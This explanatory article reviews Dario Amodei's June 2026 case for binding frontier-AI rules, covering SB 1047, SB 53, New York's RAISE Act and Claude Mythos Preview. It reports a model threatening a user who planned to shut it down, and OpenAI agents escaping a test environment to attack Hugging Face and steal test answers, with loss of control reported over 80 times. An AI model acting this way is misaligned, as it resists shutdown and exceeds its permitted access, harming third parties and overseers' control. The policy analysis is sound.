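# Dario Amodei's June 2026 argument that AI outpaces legislation and that transparency rules are no longer enough

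## Background: Amodei, Anthropic and the case for waiting, 2023–2024

On 10 June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that AI can go from a toy to a technology of the highest strategic importance in the few years that the US Congress may need to pass a law. Before the essay, Anthropic had focused on laws requiring AI developers to disclose their safety plans and test results. Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough and that government should have the power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model.

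Amodei came to AI from biology and neuroscience. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, he was one of the researchers who documented in 2018 how smoothly AI systems were improving. He later co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models and offers them to the public as a chatbot and to businesses for use in their own products. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and its investors include Google. Any law on the most advanced models would bind Anthropic and its competitors, so Amodei has a financial stake in the rules he recommends. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, takes his views seriously but advises "a healthy degree of skepticism" because of that stake.

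These laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers train them with enormous amounts of computing power, and legislators have used the number of arithmetic operations in training (training FLOP) as a rough measure of a model's capabilities.

A transparency rule requires the developer of such a model to publish its safety plans and test results and to report incidents, but nobody can use it to stop a release. Binding regulation sets a safety standard and lets an authority block, reverse or penalise a release that fails it. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A transparency rule would require the developer to disclose the finding but allow it to release the model anyway, while binding regulation would let an authority keep the model off the market until the developer had fixed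 the problem. Under liability, a court makes the developer pay after the harm has happened. Anthropic relied heavily on liability in 2024.

### What Amodei means by "powerful AI"

Amodei's worry about slow legislation depends on how capable he expects AI to become. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay mostly about the benefits of AI, lists six properties of what he calls "powerful AI", including greater raw intelligence than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Such a system can prove unsolved theorems or write difficult software from scratch. It can use everything a remote worker can, including video, mouse, keyboard and the internet, so it can also order materials and give people instructions. It carries out tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots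 and laboratory equipment through a computer.

The remaining two properties are about scale. The computers that trained the model can then run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate on one. Amodei sums all this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The copying probably matters most to a regulator. A new drug or aircraft reaches the public gradually, so problems can surface while few people are exposed, but a finished model of this kind would be available in millions of copies almost at once. The properties in the definition also need not arrive together. A model could excel at hacking while still falling short of the Nobel standard in biology, so a government that waited for all the properties to appear would act too late on some of the risks.

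In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was saying it might arrive within one to two years. He expects slow experiments, missing data, laws and human habits to limit even a country of geniuses, and he has never claimed that powerful AI would transform the world overnight.

### The Senate testimony of July 2023

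In July 2023, Amodei asked the US Senate for binding rules. His June 2026 essay gives only part of this history, portraying 2023 and 2024 as years when Anthropic could see risks approaching, but not clearly enough to base legislation on.

Amodei began his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), for a Judiciary subcommittee, with the pace of progress. The number of chips used in a training run was growing two- to fivefold a year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly 6- to 20-fold growth a year. He concluded that lawmakers should set policy for the technology of two or three years ahead, because it might look radically different from current technology.

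Amodei's main example was biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the steps in weapons production that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Based on extrapolation, he saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of them within two to three years.

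Amodei wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. Seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had just promised the White House to do some testing voluntarily. He wrote that Congress could go further by making the tests mandatory for all models and setting standards that a model had to meet before deployment. He compared AI models to cars and airplanes, a comparison he used again in June 2026. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

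Amodei took a similar position in his spoken answers, according to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's official hearing record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He supported a way to recall models found to be unsafe after passing their tests. He did not mind whether Congress created a new agency or extended the powers of an existing one, as long as Congress acted quickly, and he wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

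Amodei had one large reservation, which later developed into the case for waiting. The science of testing AI was in its infancy, and without good measurement, he told the senators, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". He asked for money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and for a testing process with "some living element to it", so that regulators could drop tests they found did not work. He asked the senators to imagine themselves a few years after the invention of flight, trying to judge which machines would crash. They would need rules that could change as people learned what makes planes safe.

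Others at the hearing were also sympathetic to regulation. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed licensing and independent testing among the ideas on which he saw bipartisan agreement forming. The two other witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted licences and compulsory recalls. This fits poorly with Amodei's later recollection that most policymakers would consider only a hands-off approach, although the subcommittee was only a small part of Congress. Its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, complained that the Senate talked a great deal about large technology companies and passed nothing.

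### SB 1047: what California proposed and what Anthropic wanted changed

SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in 2024, tested Anthropic's position. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the March version, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models of similar performance. The bill required developers to determine, before training such a model, whether they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, and to certify under penalty of perjury any finding that they could. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue safety standards, review the certificates and advise the attorney general on violations. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30 percent for repeat violations.

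On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it would support SB 1047 only with substantial amendments. Amodei has since called this letter his own, though Hank Dempsey, the company's state policy lead, signed it. Anthropic objected chiefly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. The company argued that such enforcement might suit a mature industry, but that best practices in AI safety were still being researched and the state could easily pick the wrong ones. It also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division, the agency still in the bill at that point, because its mandate was broad and vague and its staff would have no experience of building frontier models.

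In place of these provisions, Anthropic proposed requiring developers to write and publish a safety plan but letting them decide what went into it. The state could act beforehand if a company had no plan, failed to carry it out or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. Otherwise it would have to wait until a catastrophe occurred, and the developer would share liability if a weak plan had contributed to it. Anthropic expected this threat to make companies careful while leaving the choice of method to the people who knew the technology. But the harms in question start at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A lawsuit cannot undo mass casualties, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay, which weakens the deterrent against the worst disasters.

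The legislature partly accommodated Anthropic by abolishing the Frontier Model Division, moving some of its functions to the existing Government Operations Agency, and narrowing enforcement before harm occurs. On 21 August Amodei signed a second letter, in which Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm, and how mandatory audits and state guidance interacted.

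This letter is the fullest statement of Anthropic's thinking at the time. Anthropic argued that rapid progress made regulation urgent but also kept changing the methods for reducing risk, so any fixed list of methods would soon be out of date. It favored "very adaptable regulation", which could take the form of independent auditors, incentives that let companies choose their own methods, or a requirement to have a safety process without prescribing its content. Detailed rules could make more sense once best practices had settled, in as little as two to three years. Transparency alone would not be enough, because a company could declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. Amodei also doubted that Congress would act in time, which was a reason to let California go first.

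The version that passed at the end of August was still binding regulation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, its developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol with a testing procedure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Independent auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and the attorney general could sue.

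Much of the industry wanted less regulation than this. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and OpenAI thought regulation belonged with the federal government, according to a report in ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements "premature". In an interview with KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, Wiener responded to the charge that the risks were speculative. He said people were already trying to cause the harms described in the bill, and the question was whether AI would make it easier for them.

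Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, though Amodei's June essay mistakenly calls it a law. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Anthropic, by contrast, had accepted the size threshold and objected to the enforcement. Newsom and Anthropic agreed that the rules had to keep pace with the technology. Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

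### Eighteen months

On 31 October 2024, a month after the veto, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation* on its website. The company urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months and warned that the time for preventing risks in advance was running out. If they delayed, Anthropic argued, an accident could lead to a hasty law that would hold back progress and still fail to prevent the next accident.

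The company noted that the best AI score on a set of real software problems had risen from about 2 percent in October 2023 to 49 percent a year later. On the hardest section of a graduate-level science test, the best score had gone from 39 to 77 percent in ten months, close to human experts' 81 percent. Anthropic conceded that frontier models still gave would-be makers of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons only a little more help than ordinary software and the internet did, but said this advantage was growing fast.

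Anthropic proposed to base the law on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework it had adopted in September 2023. The policy requires stronger safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a defined level of dangerous ability. Anthropic said governments should make companies publish such policies and their test results, with some means of verifying them. Governments should also give companies a reason to make the policies good, perhaps by naming the threats a policy must cover or the standard it must meet. Anthropic wanted the rules to be as simple as possible, since burdensome or illogical ones would discredit the cause. It rejected regulating by use, an idea close to Newsom's, because a general-purpose chatbot has no single use. It preferred a federal law but would accept state laws as a backstop because it feared that Congress would be too slow.

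The post's eighteen-month period ended in April 2026, about six weeks before Amodei's essay. In 2024, then, Anthropic wanted governments to take early but limited action rather than wait, though it had moved a long way from the compulsory pass-or-fail tests of 2023. Amodei writes that the company concluded "the right approach at that time was transparency". He leaves out his earlier request for compulsory tests and Anthropic's repeated statements in 2024 that transparency would fall short.

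### Do Hayek and Collingridge justify the delay?

In the essay, Amodei briefly cites two ideas from outside AI to support his account. The first is economist Friedrich Hayek's argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among many people, and that no central authority can gather it. Amodei writes that regulators who must weigh complicated trade-offs without that knowledge often produce rules that are both burdensome and ineffective. The second is the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change while it is young, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

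In a footnote, Amodei writes that if Anthropic commits itself to a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, it will very likely spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items of little importance and find that some of the biggest risks are not on the list. He says this has happened several times with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can rewrite its own policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

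The footnote deserves some weight because Amodei is admitting a fault in his own company's flagship policy. But he gives no breakdown for the 95 percent figure, which reads more as an illustration than a measurement. The footnote also differs in tone from Anthropic's July 2024 letter to California, which called the same policy an effective way to manage risk and "a reasonable burden". Both accounts could be true if the total effort was modest and most of it went to the wrong things. Legislators who read the letter saw only the favourable account, along with a remark that the policy's first use had uncovered many ambiguities.

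The list of dangers was largely settled two years before Amodei's June 2026 essay. In the essay, he wanted mandatory testing for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The California Legislature had included the first two in its 2024 definition of critical harm, together with serious crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. Developers even had to consider whether a model could help create another dangerous model, which is close to the fourth. It was still uncertain how to test for these dangers and what to do about a bad result, and Amodei's argument is much stronger on those questions.

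Hayek's objection also applies less well to frontier AI than to a whole economy. In 2024 a handful of companies held the relevant knowledge, and an inspector with a right of access could have obtained a good part of it. Anthropic's complaint that a new agency would lack experience was fair, but an agency created later would also start without it. Amodei answers in the essay that disclosure would produce the evidence in the meantime, and lawmakers could then write precise rules. Disclosure does help outsiders learn, but a government would still need trained examiners and the legal authority to act on their findings, and both take time to build.

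The Collingridge dilemma is as good a reason to act early as to wait, because a technology is harder to control by the time its effects are clear. Collingridge thought forecasting mostly hopeless, and he advised societies to keep their decisions easy to correct rather than wait, so that they could change course once a technology's effects became known. For AI, that suggests a law that sets the duties early and leaves the details to a body that can revise them. Amodei had asked for much the same in 2023 with his "living element", and SB 1047 went some way towards it. The bill would require developers to write their own safety protocols and review them annually, and from 2027 the Government Operations Agency would update the definition of a covered model each year.

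The 95 percent problem is a good argument against writing a list of tests into a statute, but not against letting an agency change the list. Agencies can also be slow or yield to political influence, and Anthropic raised the concern about political influence in its July letter. Safeguards against arbitrary decisions would address that concern better than delay, and Amodei included such safeguards in his 2026 proposal for a power to block releases.

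Amodei's more practical defence is that nothing stronger was politically possible. The veto of SB 1047, even after the legislature had weakened it, partly supports this. But Anthropic was one of the companies that had asked for the bill to be weakened, and nobody knows how the original would have fared with its support. In 2025 the company backed transparency laws, beginning with California's SB 53. In January 2026, Amodei still held in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the most constructive course was to argue for limited rules while waiting to see whether the evidence would support stronger ones.

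## The transparency laws of 2025 and early 2026, and what disclosure cannot do

Transparency rules became the main form of frontier AI law in the United States during 2025, while Congress was still considering whether to let the states regulate AI. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's budget bill, originally included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei opposed the moratorium in a guest essay in the New York Times on 5 June 2025 and urged lawmakers to write transparency rules for AI companies instead. He described an internal test in which Anthropic's newest model had threatened a user who planned to shut it down. The moratorium would have lasted until 2035, well after the date of 2025 or 2026 by which he had told senators, two years earlier, that he wanted restraints in place.

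The Senate struck the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1, but the Trump administration kept up pressure on the states. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules. An executive order in December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws.

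Anthropic proposed its own federal standard in 2025 and restated it that December in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The standard would require the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce serious risks, and a system card with each release describing the model's tests and safeguards. Lying about compliance or punishing employees who raised concerns would be illegal. The requirements would stay light and flexible, and smaller companies would be exempt. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found Anthropic's to be one of the two lightest. It was also the only one with no measures to protect model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model.

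California acted first. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of experts. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. On 9 July, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, announced amendments to another of his bills, SB 53, that drew on this advice. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described the bill as building on the group's "trust, but verify" approach.

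Legislators in California and New York cut much of the verification from their bills. A California Assembly committee analysis describes a version of the state's bill that required annual third-party audits, starting only in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed the audits from the final text. CSIS reports that New York's legislators also dropped mandatory outside evaluation from their bill after fierce opposition.

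Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that his signing statement called the bill a blueprint for other states. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

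### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to large developers.

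Outsiders can't easily tell which models are above the compute line. CSIS notes that Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, listed only three models over 10^26 operations in May 2026: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On that count, the law would bind two companies. But Anthropic, which had no model on the list, published a compliance framework, so the list probably misses models that the law covers. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions and consider whether outsiders could verify them.

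A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the law. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews those safeguards before release, and how it uses outside assessors. Another topic is the security of model weights, which Anthropic's federal proposal did not include. The developer decides what to say on each topic, but must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

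"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
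- evaded the control of its developer or user

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. For most developers, the report covers basics such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but must describe the kind of information they removed. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

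Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
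- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The later sections of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's document archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), set the penalties. A large developer owes up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report as required, makes a materially false statement about these risks, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

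SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of protected employees. Everyone else at the company must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact for reports of violations.

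### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. The final version uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. According to CSIS, the main differences are that the RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days, and has no whistleblower protection, which legislators removed from an earlier draft. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

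Illinois approved SB 315 in the first half of 2026, also with Anthropic's support. Its reporting deadlines match California's, but unlike the other two laws, it requires third-party evaluation. An outside evaluator can catch a developer that breaks its promises or only partly keeps them, so Illinois restored some of the verification that California gave up. Amodei still counts SB 315 as transparency legislation.

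### A lawful but dangerous release

The table shows how the law would apply to the earlier example of a developer whose tests find that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. In this case, the developer is a large developer under SB 53, describes the finding accurately, and releases the model without fixing the problem.

| What the developer does | What SB 53 requires | Violation? |
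|---|---|---|
| Publishes a framework under which executives weigh a model's risks against its benefits | A framework that describes its approach to the ten topics | No. The law sets no minimum level of safety |
| Finds the danger in testing | A report of any critical safety incident | No. A bad test result is not an incident |
| Publishes a summary of the finding on release day, without the dangerous details | A transparency report before or at release | No. Nobody has to approve the report |
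| Calls the risk serious | No materially false or misleading statements | No |
| Releases the model anyway | Compliance with its own framework | No, because the framework allowed it |
| Learns that someone has used the model to kill 60 people | A report within 15 days, faster if more lives are in imminent danger | Only if it fails to report |

The developer would break the law if it called the model safe while knowing otherwise, left the assessment out of its report, or released the model after promising in its framework not to release one like it. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by making strict promises than vague ones.

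The developer can easily change even a strict promise. It could amend its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the amendment with a justification three weeks later, within the 30-day limit. The attorney general might argue that the published version remained binding until then, and the statute doesn't settle the point. If he won, the penalty for that violation would be at most $1 million, or less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

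A provision of SB 53 lets a safety employee report a dangerous model release to the attorney general even if the company has broken no rule. The attorney general may then pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. SB 53 doesn't give any of them the power to take the model off the market, although the state's other laws remain available.

### Alleged breaches and the OpenAI case

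The first public dispute came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its coding or other models that it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that risk level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and Midas saw no sign of them.

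OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate alone for long periods. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. Midas objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

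Disclosure worked here up to a point. Outsiders could compare the framework with the system card and find an apparent mismatch within days, and OpenAI had to answer in public. But OpenAI had written the standard, and was now interpreting an unclear passage in its own favour and supplying the evidence that it had complied. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had warned of this weakness before the law took effect, writing that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

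In a much more serious case in July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. Around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, which OpenAI traced to a combination of models, including one it had not yet released.

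SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law defines four kinds of incident. Three require injury, death or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurts nobody doesn't qualify. The fourth, deception, comes closer to covering the attack because the agents had evaded OpenAI's controls, but it requires deception of the developer and a material increase in catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener called the gap a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

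A wider definition would have solved only part of the problem. The state's later lawsuit cites OpenAI's account that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. A duty to report the incidents a developer discovers is of little use until the developer notices them. A power to block releases would not have stopped the attack, because the attack came out of internal testing.

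California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered the subpoenas with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

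No court has ruled on these allegations. The caption of the complaint cites California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, even though SB 53 covers misleading safety claims and broken safety policies. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the dangerous testing, and SB 53 provides only for a fine. If the figure of 80 is right, he also learned more about loss of control from one investigation than he was likely to learn from the incident reports SB 53 requires.

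The number of incidents companies have reported under SB 53 is not public. The law exempts the reports from California's Public Records Act, and the first anonymised annual summary is not due before 1 January 2027.

### How developers score

Several groups graded developers' safety practices in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so their results provide a baseline but don't measure the law's effect. CSIS has compiled the main results. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, assessed seven companies' safety measures for its AI Safety Index. Only three reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The Midas Project tracked how well companies had kept the voluntary safety commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

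Researchers at the University of Oxford compared companies' published frameworks with the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice for AI models and reached a more favourable result, finding substantial agreement. This is compatible with the critical scorecards, because frameworks can agree on what developers should do while most developers fail to do it. Both scorecards come from organisations that want stricter rules, and letter grades depend heavily on the grader. The three-out-of-seven count is more reliable, since anyone can check whether a company has published such tests.

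Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rated SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. The ratings cover the wording of the statute, and a law that legislators designed to be narrow was always going to score badly.

### The case for starting with disclosure

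Supporters of SB 53 presented it as a starting point, not a complete safety regime. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as beginning with structured transparency and building the evidence that later regulation would need, without halting the development of a valuable technology. Amodei gives the same reason for Anthropic's support, and he wanted scientists and the public, as well as lawmakers, to see the evidence.

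The claim that transparency rules are quick to set up is well supported. Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill on 9 July 2025, Newsom signed it 82 days later, and it was in force by New Year. The audits that the legislature dropped would not have begun until 2030. The law could be set up quickly partly because companies were already doing much of what it required. Anthropic, for example, had published a safety framework in 2023 and released system cards with its new models.

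Making such habits compulsory has some value because a company under competitive pressure can no longer drop them silently, and Anthropic gave this as a reason to welcome the law. But Anthropic also split its promises between its new Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, and its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go further. The attorney general probably cannot enforce a promise as part of the framework if it appears only in the voluntary policy, although the ban on misleading statements could still apply to it.

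The evidence is more mixed for the second half of the defence, that disclosure supplies the facts later rules need. Outsiders knew in February, from OpenAI's published framework and system card, that one of its models had reached a new level of cyber risk and how uncertain the company was about measuring autonomy. Legislators could use both facts. But the facts about the Hugging Face incident came from the victim, OpenAI's own voluntary account and outside investigators. Developers' reports to the state on incidents and internal use stay confidential, so they can inform officials but not the scientists whom Amodei also had in mind.

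### January 2026: "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei still recommended starting with transparency when he published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, less than four weeks after SB 53 took effect. Most of the essay is about what could go wrong with powerful AI. Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and doubted that society's institutions were mature enough for it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

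The legislative remedies were modest beside those warnings. Amodei wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible" and impose the least burden necessary. He cited SB 53 and RAISE as examples of laws that spare smaller companies. He also cautioned in January that when a technology moves fast, it is very easy to make rules about the wrong things, which look silly afterwards. By June he was treating that speed as a reason for legislators to hurry.

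Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, replied the same day in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026). He welcomed the call for evidence and wanted to take it further than Amodei had. He complained that the essay neglects the difference between powerful AI and "Boring AI", the ordinary tools that most state bills cover, and he expected legislators to apply its warnings to both. He doubted that revenue thresholds protect small companies as well as Amodei believes, because startups dispute this. High compliance costs could also entrench the largest developers and so worsen the concentration of power that Amodei fears.

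Frazier would reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". How close this is to Amodei's position depends on what counts as proof. If a dangerous result in a laboratory test is enough, the two positions are close. If proof means harm in the world, legislators would write the first rule only after the first catastrophe, and they may not have much time to write a second if the model exists in millions of copies.

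Frazier's most practical suggestion was that AI laws should contain sunset clauses, so that they expire unless renewed, and should require the collection of data on whether they work. He meant this as protection against needless rules, but it would work just as well against weak ones. SB 53 has no expiry date. The Department of Technology will send the legislature recommendations on the law's definitions every year, but the legislature can ignore them. If the law had been due to expire at the end of 2026, California would have had to decide again that autumn, in light of the Hugging Face attack, whether disclosure was enough.

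## Spring 2026: Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that the risks had arrived

In January 2026 Amodei was waiting for evidence strong enough to justify binding rules. By June he thought he had it, mostly from his own company. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to offer it to the public. Amodei wrote in the June essay that the model "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

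Amodei's case for binding rules requires that the capability is real, that it makes serious harm likely, and that the harm is of a kind disclosure rules could not have dealt with. The evidence for the capability is much better than the evidence for the other two.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its general skill with code and reasoning. The company's staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems, the company's first review of this kind. In testing, the model independently found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the developers did not know about. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company restricted access because the skills that help defenders find such flaws would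 also help attackers use them.

A footnote in the same document states that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The policy's risk assessment covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in each area. The assessment had no heading for cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to restrict the model. This omission illustrates Amodei's complaint about fixed lists better than any example in his essay. Anthropic's managers therefore restricted the model on their own judgment, not because a written rule required it.

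### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, rather than releasing it generally, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. One of the first flaws the model found had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

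By 22 May, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairing flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to their maintainers, 75 had been patched. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports.

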